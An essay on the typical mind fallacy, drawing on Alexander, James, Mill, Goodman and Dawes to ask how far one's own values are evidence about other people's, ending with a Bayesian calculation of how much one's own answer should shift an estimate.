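# Generalizing from one example: what a person's introspection can show about the values of others

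## The inference from one's own mind to the minds of others

People often work out what others want by asking what they would want themselves. A manager who would gladly trade some pay for an extra week of holiday offers her staff the holiday, and is puzzled when most of them ask for the money instead. She may not notice that she inferred their preferences from her own, because the inference is so ordinary. It is also often correct. She was right, for example, to assume without asking that her staff would dislike being shouted at. Philosophers and psychologists have written about this inference since at least the nineteenth century, mostly as a source of error.

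The manager starts from introspection, which means learning about one's own mental states by attending to them rather than inferring them from behaviour. She learns about her values this way. A person's values are what they treat as worth pursuing, protecting or respecting, including how they rank these things when they conflict. Her mistake was about the ranking, since she and her staff all value both time and money but differ over which comes first. Social projection is using one's own traits, opinions or values to estimate those of others, whether or not the estimate is justified. Someone who assumes, without enough evidence, that other people's minds work like their own commits the typical mind fallacy.

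### Berman's term and Alexander's extensions

In *Generalizing From One Example* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander took the phrase "typical mind fallacy" from David Berman, a philosopher at Trinity College Dublin who had taught him.

Berman's usual example was a nineteenth-century dispute over whether people literally see pictures in their minds or only talk as if they do. Each side assumed that everyone's experience was like its own, until Francis Galton's survey found people of both kinds. In an interview for The Irish Times, *Is your ‘true self’ a kind of ghost?*, Berman traced his interest to a university teacher who could not form mental images at all. From there he came to believe that dualists, who hold that mind and body are separate, and monists, who hold that only one kind of stuff exists, are natural types of person, each building a theory on how their own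 mind feels. On this account, a dualist supposes that monists share the dualist's experience but can't find the words for it.

The evidence for these types is thin for so large a claim, though Berman thought it strong. It came from his reading of dead philosophers and from one-to-one conversations in which he judged which type he was talking to. Two people can also have much the same experience and still disagree about what it proves. But even if the theory of types is wrong, a thinker may mistake a feature of their own mind for a feature of minds in general.

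It also isn't new. William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that until very recently all philosophers had supposed there was "a typical human mind which all individual minds were like". He suggested that differences in the sharpness of people's mental images had helped prolong the dispute between Locke and Berkeley over abstract ideas. Yet James made the same assumption himself. A few pages earlier, he rejects David Hume's view that mental images copy their originals in full detail, saying that the slightest introspective glance will show anyone that it is false, and he adds that Hume surely had vague images too. James was probably right about Hume, but his evidence was chiefly his own introspection.

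Alexander extended the idea from the structure of the mind to personality. He describes himself as extremely introverted, and recalls that other children at school kept dragging him away from his books to join rough games. Each side projected its own personality onto the other and badly misjudged the other's motives. The children thought he wanted to play but was too shy to join in, and he thought they could only be interrupting his reading to annoy him.

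Alexander later extended the idea again, to the people one happens to know. A survey had found that about two thirds of high school students had cheated on tests and about a third had shoplifted. Neither he nor anyone he knew had done either, and he spent an afternoon looking for proof that the survey was wrong but found none. This is strictly a different mistake, because a circle of friends is a sample of many minds, all observed from outside. But both mistakes rely on a convenient sample that the person never picked and does not think of as a sample.

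### Why the error is hard to notice

Alexander once shared a house with a noisy woman. Noise stopped him from sleeping, studying or concentrating, but when he asked her to be quieter, she told him he was oversensitive and should mellow out. She was very neat and shouted at him for leaving things out of place. He told her to mellow out, since nobody could see the dust on the dresser. It did not occur to him at the time that neatness might be as necessary to her as quiet was to him.

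Each of them knew from the inside how much their own need mattered but saw only the other's behaviour. Judged against the observer's own mind, that behaviour looked excessive, so the observer put it down to a quirk or to stubbornness. Alexander calls the error invisible for this reason. Nothing in the quarrel reveals that the two minds are built differently, because each person can already explain the disagreement by assuming that the other is perverse or confused. When Alexander first heard about the dispute over mental images, he thought that anybody who denied having them must be a fanatic or insane.

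There is a wrinkle in the housemate story that Alexander doesn't remark on. He came to understand her by using himself as the model: he knew what it was like to find something unbearable that others barely noticed, and he supposed that dust affected her in that way. This is projection as well, at a more general level, and it seems to have brought him closer to the truth than he had been before. (It may also have been too generous. Perhaps she just liked a tidy dresser.)

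When Alexander was a schoolteacher, his assumptions about other minds were easier to check, because there were plenty of data on which teaching methods students enjoy and learn from. He had suffered under some of those methods as a boy and didn't want to inflict them on anyone else, so he tried the sort of creative lessons he would have loved. Those lessons did not work, but something close to the teaching he had hated did. He concluded that his own teachers had been competent and that he had been the outlier.

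Alexander explains the mistake as a result of how people simulate others. They imagine how they would react themselves, adjust for the differences they know about, and expect the other person to react that way. They can't adjust for differences they don't know about, and someone who has never compared their mind with others doesn't know what those differences are. LessWrong's short entry on the fallacy adds that people lack insight into which of their traits are common and which are rare. In the classroom case, a teacher with ordinary tastes who followed the same gut feeling would have chosen the ordinary methods and done well. Projection failed for Alexander because he was unusual, and he could not have discovered that by introspecting harder.

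### The post held to its own standard

Alexander then applies the idea to dating, in the weakest part of the post. He writes that some men claim that women pass over decent male friends for domineering men who treat them badly, or that women want men to lie to them. Most of the women he asked called this nonsense. He sides, somewhat reluctantly, with the "seduction community", men who study and practise techniques for attracting women, because they had put a lot of work into the subject and by their own account did well. He suggests that the women who disagreed were generalizing from themselves, and that they were a poor guide to women at large because they were the kind whom a shy and somewhat geeky man gets to know, or who publish opinions about gender online.

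That last observation is fair, but it also applies to the men, who were self-selected, reported their own successes, and had met only some women. A commenter on Alexander's post with more than five years in the community said that pickup artists have a fairly good model of young, extraverted women of average intelligence, because they meet those women most often, and that the model gets worse as women differ from that type. The same commenter warned that a theory can get results without being true. A rule that predicts the behaviour of 30 per cent of women better than chance helps a man who had no idea before, and each success will then seem to him to confirm the whole theory. The commenter added that most pickup artists do not believe that women want to be deceived.

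Every woman Alexander asked also had inside knowledge of one woman's preferences, her own, while the men had inside knowledge of none. A reader who discounts the women for generalizing from one case, but trusts the men, who generalized from cases they could see only from outside, is using the fallacy as a reason to doubt only one side of the disagreement.

In his defense, what people do is sometimes better evidence of what they want than what they say, and the men at least claimed to report what women did. He also accepted that many unflattering generalizations about men were well supported, although he would not have applied them to himself or to any man he knew. And he admits that the post grows less rigorous as it goes on. Still, the two samples were skewed and disagreed with each other, so he needed a better one to settle the question.

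### Errors that resemble it

Several other named mistakes involve reading one's own mind into something else, and writers often run them together.

James, who coined the term "psychologist's fallacy", describes it in his chapter on method as the psychologist's confusion of their own standpoint with that of the mental state they are reporting on. The psychologist knows the state from outside, along with its causes and its object, and wrongly assumes that the state includes that knowledge. A researcher makes this mistake if they know that a baby is crying from hunger and therefore credit the baby with the thought "I am hungry", even if they don't believe that the baby's mind is generally like an adult's. Later writers often define the term more loosely as expecting others to respond as one would oneself, which is the typical mind fallacy.

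In the mind projection fallacy, people project their own thinking onto the world rather than onto another mind. The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, distinguished two forms: treating the products of one's own imagination as real properties of nature, and treating one's own ignorance as a sign that nature is undetermined. He repeatedly criticized statisticians for calling data "random" as though randomness were a physical property of the data, when the word describes what the observer does not know.

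The mind projection fallacy can lead to the typical mind fallacy. LessWrong's *Mind Projection Fallacy* describes someone who enjoys chocolate, concludes that tastiness is a property of the chocolate, and infers that everyone else must like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Mind Projection Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, points to old science fiction magazines whose covers show alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. He suggests that the artist never reasoned that all possible minds desire the same things, and probably never asked how an alien would see the woman. An artist who takes her attractiveness to be simply a fact about her has no reason to ask about the alien's mind. The same may happen with values. Someone who treats the worth of hard work as a plain fact about hard work will think that a person who does not care for it has missed something.

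In the 1990s, the psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues used the term "naive realism" for the conviction that one sees the world objectively. A naive realist expects reasonable people with the same information to agree, and assumes that those who still disagree are ignorant, irrational or biased. A football spectator who concludes that the other side's supporters must be lying or blind, because they saw the match differently, is a naive realist. In a study published in 1954, students from Dartmouth and Princeton watched the same film of a rough football match between their universities, and the Princeton students counted twice as many Dartmouth fouls as the Dartmouth students did.

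People do not always assume that other minds resemble their own, and they may assume the opposite about opponents. *Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared how differently two opposing sides saw the facts with how differently people thought the sides saw them. The participants were partisans in the American abortion debate and people divided over a racially charged incident at Howard Beach. Real differences were common, but people overestimated them far more often than they underestimated them. People seem to expect agreement at first, but to expect too little of it once they see someone as an opponent.

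Hasty generalization is drawing a broad conclusion from too few cases, as when a tourist meets two rude waiters and decides that the whole city is rude. The typical mind fallacy is the special case in which the sample is oneself. The tourist can see how small the sample is, but people who consult their own preferences seldom think of this as sampling.

The opposite error is to assume without evidence that one is different from other people. LessWrong calls this the atypical mind fallacy, the belief that nobody else has a mind or thoughts like one's own. A student makes this mistake when she has not followed a lecture but keeps quiet because she is sure that everyone else has. Psychologists study a related error called false uniqueness. Alexander's post could encourage the fallacy. He ends by telling his readers that nearly all of them are extreme outliers on every psychometric test, and a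 reader who believes this may stop using their own mind as evidence about others, even where it is ordinary.

### The argument in four premises

Applied to values, the case against relying on oneself comes to this:

1. Each person observes only one mind from the inside, their own.
2. One case shows little about a varied group.
3. People vary in their values.
4. A person's report of their own values is itself imperfect.

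Therefore, finding a value in oneself is only weak evidence that other people hold it.

The first premise limits only what a person can observe directly. People can still learn about other minds by asking. James already described a new experimental psychology that still relied on introspective reports but collected them on a large scale and averaged them to reduce the effect of individual observers' errors. The premise matters when someone could have asked others but relied on their own introspection instead.

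The argument needs the second and third premises together. If a group were perfectly uniform in some trait, one member would reveal everything about that trait in the rest, so the second premise alone is no objection to generalizing about uniform traits. The third premise adds that people vary, which is surely truer of some values than of others. We can guess without a survey that a stranger would rather avoid severe pain, but Alexander's feelings about dust told him next to nothing about his housemate's.

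James is useful again on the fourth premise, because he relied on introspection "first and foremost and always" and still judged it difficult and fallible. He thought a prompt report of a strong feeling such as anger was probably safe. He was less sure about reports of weaker feelings, of how feelings compare with one another, and of motives, and he asked who knows for what motive many actions were done, or whether there was any motive at all. The last two doubts apply to reports of values, since a value involves a ranking and often appears as a motive. He also held that all observation has the same difficulty, which is a reason to check introspective reports against other evidence rather than discard them.

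Even so, one's own case is some evidence of what others value. It would be no evidence only if people's values were unrelated to one another, which is a much stronger claim than the third premise. The manager is an employee too, and shares many of her staff's circumstances. Before she asked anyone, her own liking for time off gave her some reason to think that others would like it, and a fair reason to include it among the options when she asked. It gave her much less reason to think that they would rank it above money, and almost none once they told her that they wouldn't.

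## When a single case supports a general claim

Philosophers have argued about reasoning from one's own case mostly when asking whether other people have minds at all, a more basic question than what other people value. Hardly anyone doubts that other people have minds, but philosophers disagree about what justifies the belief. Because each person directly observes only one mind, they have had to work out when a single case is enough to support a general claim.

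### Mill's argument from analogy

John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He asked how he knew that the walking, speaking figures around him had sensations and thoughts. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* reproduces, comes to this:

1. I know in my own case that a body like mine is a condition of having feelings.
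2. I know in my own case that feelings cause certain acts and outward signs.
3. Other people have bodies like mine.
4. Other people show the same acts and outward signs.

Therefore, other people probably have feelings too.

Mill had in mind a chain in which something happens to the body, a feeling follows, and behaviour follows the feeling. He could observe all three in himself but only the first and last in other people, so he inferred the feeling. *Other Minds*, another encyclopedia article, uses the example of toothache. A person learns from his own case that a decayed tooth goes with pain, and that pain goes with groaning and holding his jaw. When he sees someone else with a decayed tooth holding her jaw, he concludes that she has toothache.

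The philosophers Don Locke and Norman Malcolm objected that the argument's only evidence about feelings comes from one person. Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* takes John Dupré as representative. Dupré compares Mill's reasoner to someone who comes across a radio and concludes that all hard rectangular objects make complicated noises. He says we usually have no reason to think that a single case is typical. The problem is worse here because the argument is meant to settle whether one's own consciousness is typical.

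Writers often cite Ludwig Wittgenstein in support. In section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he imagines someone who says he knows what "pain" means only from his own case, and asks how that person can generalize the one case "so irresponsibly". But Wittgenstein's complaint is mainly about how the word gets its meaning, not the size of the sample. He describes a group of people who each have a box that nobody else can look into, and who each call whatever is in it a "beetle". The boxes might hold different things, or nothing, and the group could still use the word, so its meaning can't come from what is in the box. If he is right, the problem is in Mill's opening words, "I know in my own case", and more cases would not fix it.

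That objection is serious for a theory of how we learn words for sensations, but less so for an inference about values, because children learn what "liking to be alone" means partly from watching people shut the door and turn down invitations. Someone who has learned the phrase this way can still ask how many other people it fits, and whether the fact that it fits him is evidence that it fits them.

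### Which replies survive

A. J. Ayer replied that he had many cases. Over a lifetime, a person observes a mental state and a piece of behaviour together thousands of times, in all sorts of circumstances. The reply fails because all these cases come from the same person. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* points out that they show at most that many instances of behaviour go with mental states, which could be true even if some human bodies had no mental states. Mill needed a conclusion about every human body. Likewise, a man who has enjoyed a thousand evenings alone has excellent evidence that he will enjoy the next one, but he has still sampled only one person.

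*Other Minds* describes a more promising defence of the same kind. If other people reason from themselves to me, I can check their conclusions about my thoughts and feelings. I would find most of them true, so the method works in the cases I can test. These cases all concern me, but any observer can check only some of a method's conclusions. This is a fair defence of inferences about minds, although it still tests the method on one person. It gives much less support to inferences about values. Alexander's schoolmates would have been right to infer from themselves that he had a mind, but he could tell that they were wrong to infer that he wanted to join their games.

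In 1972, Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson argued that the objectors were wrong to count cases. We need many cases only when one is not enough to establish that one thing causes another. They thought one was enough here, because a person could establish the link between mental states and behaviour by observing himself.

Hyslop later found a weakness in how this link was used. Someone who infers pain from a stranger's wince assumes that like effects have like causes, which isn't generally true. A wet floor may come from a spilt bucket or a burst pipe, and the wince might have a purely physical cause. It is safer to assume that like causes have like effects, so Hyslop started the inference with the brain instead. He argued that physical states of a person's body cause his mental states, that other people's bodies are in similar states, and that other people therefore have similar mental states.

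Hyslop's version is better, but nobody can complete it by introspection. People do not feel their brains at work, and they know that other people's brains resemble their own only because anatomists have examined them. A person also can't find out from his own case which features of his brain matter, because he can't compare himself with and without his particular nervous system, as he can with and without a toothache. He has to rely on what he knows about bodies in general to be confident that the small differences between his brain and his neighbour's do not determine which of them is conscious.

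*Induction on a Single Case* (Weatherson 2004) argues that a single case can support a general claim. If a friend sees a film and tells you the ending, she has spoiled it for you, even though you are going to a different showing, because you know that films nearly always end the same way each time. But it would be foolish to infer from Al Gore's winning the most votes in one presidential election that he would win the most in the next. Weatherson thinks the inference to other minds is like the film. People who have inferred from their own bodies to other people's have usually been right, both inside and out, and X-rays have revealed further similarities. Several of his readers replied that this is no longer induction from a single case, since many earlier cases support it. He regards that as a dispute about words, and for present purposes he seems right, since either way one new case may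 be enough for someone who already knows a good deal.

Robert Pargetter tried to justify belief in other people's minds without relying on one's own case. He argued that we believe in them for the same sort of reason that scientists believe in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. He found the rival explanations implausible, whether that God works other people like puppets, that only I have mental states behind my behaviour, or that others have mental states entirely unlike mine. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour alone does not get us this far, because an observer could not learn that pain hurts from an outside description of a groan. Benham agrees that explanation needs some help from analogy, because a person's own experience makes a conscious cause of the groan more plausible at the start than an unconscious one.

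So we should reject both Ayer's appeal to many occasions and the blanket objection to single cases. Hyslop's causal argument survives if it can draw on biology, and Pargetter's survives if it can draw on one's own experience. Melnyk proposed roughly this combination. This is a judgement on an unsettled question. According to the older Stanford entry, none of the solutions has majority support.

### From having a mind to having particular values

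Most of this literature is about whether other people have minds at all. Anita Avramides calls this the "thick" sceptical problem and distinguishes it from the "thin", everyday problem of being wrong about what someone else is thinking or feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers in the past gave little or no attention to whether solving the thick problem would help with the thin one. The question of what other people value is part of the thin problem, and the causal argument helps much less with it.

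The argument works only if similar causes are present in both people. Inferring "she has a mind" from "I have a mind" requires only causes that nearly all living people share, such as a working human brain. But my preference for being alone may come from my temperament, my upbringing, the size of the house I grew up in, and a bad experience at a party when I was twelve. She had different parents and different experiences, so the principle that like causes have like effects gives no reason to expect her to share my preference. If anything, it suggests that people with different histories will differ.

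One's own case is still useful evidence about some values. The wishes to avoid severe pain and to eat when hungry come largely from mechanisms that nearly all human bodies contain, so the causal argument works about as well for them as it does for minds. The argument gets weaker as a value depends more on things that vary from one life to another, and it is usually weakest for rankings, like the manager's preference for holiday over pay.

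To use the causal argument on a value, a person would therefore have to know where the value came from, which is often hard. Someone who loves solitude may attribute it to a crowded childhood, but he can't check whether he would still love it if he had grown up in a quieter home.

Explanation works better here than analogy. If a colleague leaves every party at nine and takes her holidays alone, the hypothesis that she likes solitude explains this well, whether or not the observer likes solitude himself. Pargetter considered it an advantage of his method that it could reveal minds that think and feel differently from one's own. One's own case is still useful because it suggests what to look for. An observer who has never wanted to be alone might not think of the hypothesis, and might decide that she is unhappy. But once he has thought of it, her behaviour and her own account of it should count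 for more than his feelings about parties.

The objection that the conclusion can't be checked, which troubled Mill's critics a good deal, also matters less for values. We can't directly check a conclusion about another person's experiences, because it is logically impossible to have those experiences as that person does. Hyslop and Jackson answered that nobody can refute such a conclusion either, so the two facts cancel out. We don't need this answer for values if we take it for granted that other people have minds, because we can ask them what they value and see what they choose.

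### Mill's puzzle

Mill noticed the general problem in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, people who trust his work expect every other sample to behave the same way. Yet all the black crows ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who had caught a grey crow in some unexplored country. Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough for a complete induction, while a great many sometimes do little to establish a general claim. He said that anyone who could answer knew more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients.

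A century earlier, David Hume had similarly observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Resemblance alone therefore can't justify generalizing from one case, because things can be alike in respects that are irrelevant to the claim.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman largely explained when a single case supports a general claim. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, it is more credible that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, it is no more credible that the other men are. The two inferences have the same form and the same number of cases, but we bring different background beliefs to them. We expect samples of a metal to have the same conductivity, but we don't expect men in a room to have the same birth order.

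Goodman called a belief of this higher kind an overhypothesis, and explained it with bags of marbles. Suppose someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that each holds marbles of a single colour, though the colour differs from bag to bag. This is evidence that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour. When she draws one red marble from a new bag, she can be fairly confident that the rest are red, although none of the earlier bags held red marbles. If the earlier bags had held mixed colours, she could have inferred little about the rest from one red marble. The overhypothesis concerns only how alike the marbles in a bag are, which this report calls homogeneity.

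Weatherson's argument about films relies on an overhypothesis of this kind, and Hyslop's argument needs one from biology. People have compared many bodily features across many bodies and found that most of the basic ones are widely shared, so a person who discovers a new organ in himself can reasonably expect others to have it.

Introspection may tell a person that he values solitude, but it can't tell him whether people are alike in this, because he has examined only one of them. To learn that, he has to observe other people or draw on what he knows about similar traits. If he has seen his friends differ over noise, tidiness and rough games, he has some reason to expect them to differ over solitude as well. If he has never looked and still generalizes confidently, he is relying on an overhypothesis, the assumption that people are alike in such traits, without evidence for it.

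### Floridium and the Barratos

People who have never heard of Goodman often reason in this way. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, asked 46 psychology students at the University of Michigan to imagine exploring a little-known Pacific island. There they found a sample of a rare element, floridium, that conducted electricity and burned with a green flame; a blue bird called a shreeble that nested in a eucalyptus tree; and a brown, obese man from the Barratos tribe. The students guessed what percentage of all floridium, shreebles or Barratos men had each property, and explained their guesses. Some students read about one case of each kind, some about three and some about twenty, and all the cases of a kind had the same properties.

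Even after one sample, the students' most common estimate was that 100 per cent of floridium would conduct electricity. Their most common estimate was also 100 per cent for the green flame and the tribesman's colour. They were more cautious about obesity, even after twenty obese men, than they were about floridium after one sample. The number of cases clearly affected their estimates for obesity, but hardly affected those for the properties they thought uniform.

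The students' explanations fit Goodman's account well. Thirty-one of the 46 justified their guess about conductivity by saying that an element is the same throughout, and on average they expected 98 per cent of floridium to conduct. Thirty-one also justified their guess about obesity by saying that people vary, and on average they expected only 53 per cent of the men to be obese. These averages combine the students who read about one, three and twenty cases. Within each question, students who thought the group was uniform also gave higher estimates than those who thought it varied.

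The study was small and used an imaginary island, and none of its questions was about values. A bigger limitation is that all the students knew they were looking at a sample, because the questionnaire used that word and gave the number of cases. Nisbett and colleagues argue that people reason statistically when the sampling is this obvious, but often don't when it is obscure. For example, one of the researchers had long believed that people exaggerated the rain in England, because it had drizzled only twice during ten days he once spent in London.

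In another of their experiments, students advised a school-leaver called David on which of two colleges to choose. His friends at a small liberal arts college were happy there, while his friends at an Ivy League university had many complaints. David then spent a day at each and had the opposite impression. In this version, 74 per cent of students recommended the university, which David had liked. When other students read that he had chosen what to see on each campus by dropping a pencil onto a list, only 56 per cent recommended it. Choosing this way made his day a better sample, since it removed some of the bias in what he saw. But it also reminded students that his day was a sample, and they trusted it less. When people consult their own values, nothing similar reminds them that they are relying on a sample.

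People can also be wrong about how alike the members of a group are. George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a male student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and asked them to predict what 100 other participants had chosen. The students generalized more from his choice when they thought that he and the other participants came from the rival university. They seem to have thought that students at the rival university were more alike than students at their own.

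Nisbett and colleagues found a similar but statistically marginal difference between Michigan and Ohio State. They also asked some students beforehand to list the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at the university. This made the students generalize more, mainly when judging their own university. If making such a list can change how alike a student thinks his classmates are, his sense of how similar their values are is probably not very firm either.

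### Which group the case belongs to

Even a reliable belief about homogeneity is about a particular group, and every person belongs to many groups. John Venn raised this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira and that nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it, and asked what to advise John Smith, an Englishman with consumption. Both statistics apply to Smith, but they support opposite advice.

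Hans Reichenbach named this the problem of the reference class, and recommended using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. This is sensible, but it doesn't always give an answer. There may be good figures for Englishmen and for consumptives, but none for consumptive Englishmen. And if we keep adding facts about John Smith, we arrive at a class that contains only him.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that this difficulty affects the other main theories of probability as well as the frequency theory, at least in the versions that offer real guidance about what to believe. He thought that part of the problem disappears if we accept that a probability is always relative to a condition. John Smith then has no single true chance of doing well in Madeira, only one chance given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive.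 But he still has to decide whether to go, and Hájek conceded that the problem of which condition to use remains.

Venn and Reichenbach reasoned from a group to a person. Someone who generalizes from their own values reasons in the opposite direction and meets the same problem. Ruth, for example, is a fifty-year-old freelance translator who grew up with six siblings in a small flat. She values solitude so highly that she would turn down well-paid work to keep her evenings to herself. What does her preference suggest about other people?

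If Ruth thinks of herself as a human being, her wish for time alone suggests that others like some too, but it is little evidence of how many would give up money for it. If she thinks of herself as a freelance translator, she can generalize to other translators with more confidence, since people who hate working alone have a reason to avoid the job or leave it. If she thinks of herself as a child from a crowded home, the conclusion depends on whether such homes leave most children longing for quiet or uneasy without company, in which case Ruth is the exception in her family. And if she has just had guests for three weeks, almost anyone in her position might want to be alone, but that would be because of the long visit more than because of what people value.

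She could also count herself among people who live alone by choice and conclude that nearly all of them value solitude. That would be true, but she would learn nothing from it, because she would have used that value to pick the group.

If Ruth is planning a shared office for translators, she wants to know what translators value, and it doesn't much matter what her brothers think. But she also needs to know whether she likes solitude for a reason that applies to other translators. If she took up translating because she already liked being alone, and others take it up for the same reason, her own taste is a fair guide to theirs, but it is a poor guide if it comes from sharing a bedroom with three sisters.

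Benham meets the same problem in the argument for other minds. He holds that an analogy depends on how similar two things are, not on how many cases there are, but he admits that the similarities must be relevant. He and his table both have three dimensions, are the same distance from San Diego, and are not the number three, but this gives him no reason to think that the table is conscious. He has no general rule for telling which similarities are relevant, and suggests that we will have to rely largely on background knowledge and practical purposes. He adds that every kind of inductive reasoning has this problem, so it is no special objection to analogy. That is a reasonable defence, but it doesn't help Ruth choose between translators and children from crowded homes.

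### Who reports their values

Besides examining their own values, people learn about values from what others write about theirs, but these writers are not a random sample of any group that readers care about. Someone who publishes an essay in praise of solitude liked solitude enough to write about it, and probably spent many hours alone doing so. Sociable people have less reason to spend that much time alone writing in defense of company. A reader of twenty such essays has twenty cases instead of one, but they were all selected in the same way.

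Benham distinguishes the size of a sample from how representative it is. A tiny sample can represent a very uniform group, as one lump of gold does. But even a huge sample can be badly skewed. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt, who went on to win all but two states. The magazine had drawn its mailing list largely from car registrations and telephone directories, and the people who replied differed from those who did not.

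Selection can also favour unusual cases. A person whose tastes match those of the people around him seldom has reason to notice them, let alone explain them in print. Alexander wrote about his introversion because it had set him at odds with other children. Published accounts of a value may therefore come disproportionately from people who hold it strongly and from people whose neighbours do not hold it, and neither kind of account is good evidence of how common the value is.

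Introspection avoids some of this. Nobody chooses their own mind as the example because of what it values, so Ruth did not come to her own attention by writing a good essay. But a value can affect who asks whether other people share it. Ruth's liking for lunch has little to do with why she wonders whether other people like having it. A philosopher who wonders whether people value an examined life, and finds on reflection that he does, would probably not have been reflecting on the question if he had not valued it.

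## How much one's own answer should count

In the 1980s, two researchers argued that people can reasonably use their own answers to predict other people's. Psychologists had long treated this practice, called social projection, as irrational. They reasoned that a person's own answer is a single case, which anyone with other information should ignore. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, treated a person's own attitude as one clue to weigh against whatever else they know about the people they are predicting. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restates a more general case that he first made in 1989. He argues that even someone who knows nothing else about a group they belong to should expect it to be somewhat like them, and that we can calculate how much.

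### One draw from an urn

Suppose an urn holds 100 chips, each red or blue, and every mixture from no blue chips to 100 is equally likely. The best estimate of the share of blue chips is 50 per cent. Then you draw one chip, and it is blue.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, work out how far drawing one blue chip from an urn of 100 red and blue chips should move an estimate of the percentage that are blue. Before the draw, each of the 101 possible mixtures has a probability of just under 1 per cent. A mostly blue urn is more likely to yield a blue chip than a mostly red one, so each mixture's new probability should be proportional to its share of blue chips. The mixture with 80 blue chips rises to about 1.6 per cent, and the all-red mixture drops to zero. Averaging the mixtures, weighted by their new probabilities, gives an estimate of 67 per cent. A red chip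 would have lowered the estimate to 33 per cent.

In one example, a woman enjoys Bergman's films and her fiancé doesn't, and her estimate of how many people enjoy them is higher than his. If both thought every level of popularity equally likely before considering their own reactions, she should estimate that 67 per cent of people enjoy the films, and he should estimate 33 per cent. They can't both be right, but neither has reasoned badly. Once they tell each other their answers, each has one yes and one no, so both should return to an estimate of 50 per cent.

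Dawes argues that a single draw must make some difference to what you believe. If it made none, your belief before the second draw would be the same as before the first, so the second should make no difference either, and nor should the hundred-thousandth. He also points out that correlation works in both directions. Patients readily accept that an operation which succeeds for most people will probably succeed for them. The same correlation makes one person's case some evidence of what is common in the group.

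In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues introduced the term "false consensus effect" for the finding that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. One argument for calling it false was that people's errors lean towards their own answers. But if you estimate the average weight at a college from five random students who happen to be heavy, your error will lean towards them too. This is true of any estimate from a sample, so it doesn't show bias. Dawes thought the people in the 1977 study were right to count their own choices.

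### The size of the adjustment

The equal chances in the urn are an example of a prior, the probabilities a person assigns before seeing the evidence. Statisticians often describe a prior about a share with a beta distribution, which has two positive numbers, a and b. These work like counts of earlier yes and no answers, respectively.

Suppose the manager wonders what share of employees would choose an extra week's holiday over the money. Before she consults her own preference, her estimate is a/(a + b). Her own answer adds one to the stock, so the estimate becomes:

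- (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) if she would take the holiday
- a/(a + b + 1) if she would take the money

The gap between the two is 1/(a + b + 1), and it measures how much her own answer counts.

The gap is also the correlation between the answers of two random employees. For yes-or-no answers, that correlation is how much more likely the second person is to say yes if the first says yes rather than no, which is the difference between the two formulas. The answers are correlated only because the manager doesn't know what share of employees want the holiday. If she knew that exactly 40 per cent wanted it, she could learn nothing about one employee's answer from another's, or from her own.

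With a = b = 1, every share is equally likely, as in the urn, and her answer moves her estimate to 67 or 33 per cent. Few adults know so little about other people. With a = b = 4, she starts by thinking that the split is probably not far from even. Her answer then moves her estimate to 5/9 or 4/9, about 56 or 44 per cent, a gap of 11 points.

Suppose she is sure that nearly everybody gives the same answer but has no idea which, like someone holding a new bag from Goodman's stack, where all the marbles in a bag are the same colour. Setting a = b = 0.1 roughly describes this, and her own answer then moves the estimate to 92 or 8 per cent. But even in a group that mostly agrees, one's own answer counts this much only when one doesn't already know which answer is common. We already know that almost everyone wants to avoid severe pain, so consulting our own wish to avoid it tells us almost nothing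 new about others.

An unexpected answer also moves the estimate further than an expected one. If a = 9 and b = 1, the manager's estimate starts at 90 per cent. Her own yes raises it only to 91, but a no lowers it to 82. So a man who finds he doesn't care about something he thought everyone cared about has some reason to suspect he isn't the only one.

Dawes had trouble persuading his colleagues that one answer should count at all. He showed them a table of three people's answers to two questions, in which one person said yes to the first and two said yes to the second. If each person guesses that half the group said yes to each question, the average squared error is 1/36. If each person instead guesses that 5/9 said yes when their own answer was yes, and 4/9 when it was no, the error falls by about 11 per cent, to 2/81. The colleagues accepted this, but only because each person made up a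 third of the group and so helped to produce the share they were estimating.

They were right about the table. If each person had to estimate only the other two people's answers, someone who said yes should expect fewer yeses from them than someone who said no, because removing one yes from such a small group noticeably lowers the share that remains. But the argument also works for large groups. Suppose thousands of people answer two questions in the same proportions as in the table, and one of them doesn't know which question is the popular one. She is twice as likely to say yes to the popular question as to the other, so if she says yes, she should still estimate that 5/9 of the group did too. Her answer is evidence about the others' answers even if it doesn't influence them, just as drawing a blue chip is evidence about the other chips without changing their color.

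### Adding other people's answers

If the manager asks n other employees and k of them say yes, she adds their answers to the stock as well. Her estimate is then (a + k + 1)/(a + b + n + 1) if she would say yes herself and (a + k)/(a + b + n + 1) if she would say no. The gap between the two estimates shrinks to 1/(a + b + n + 1).

| Other answers known | Gap if a = b = 1 | Gap if a = b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
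| 0 | 33 points | 11 points |
| 1 | 25 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 8 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 3 points |

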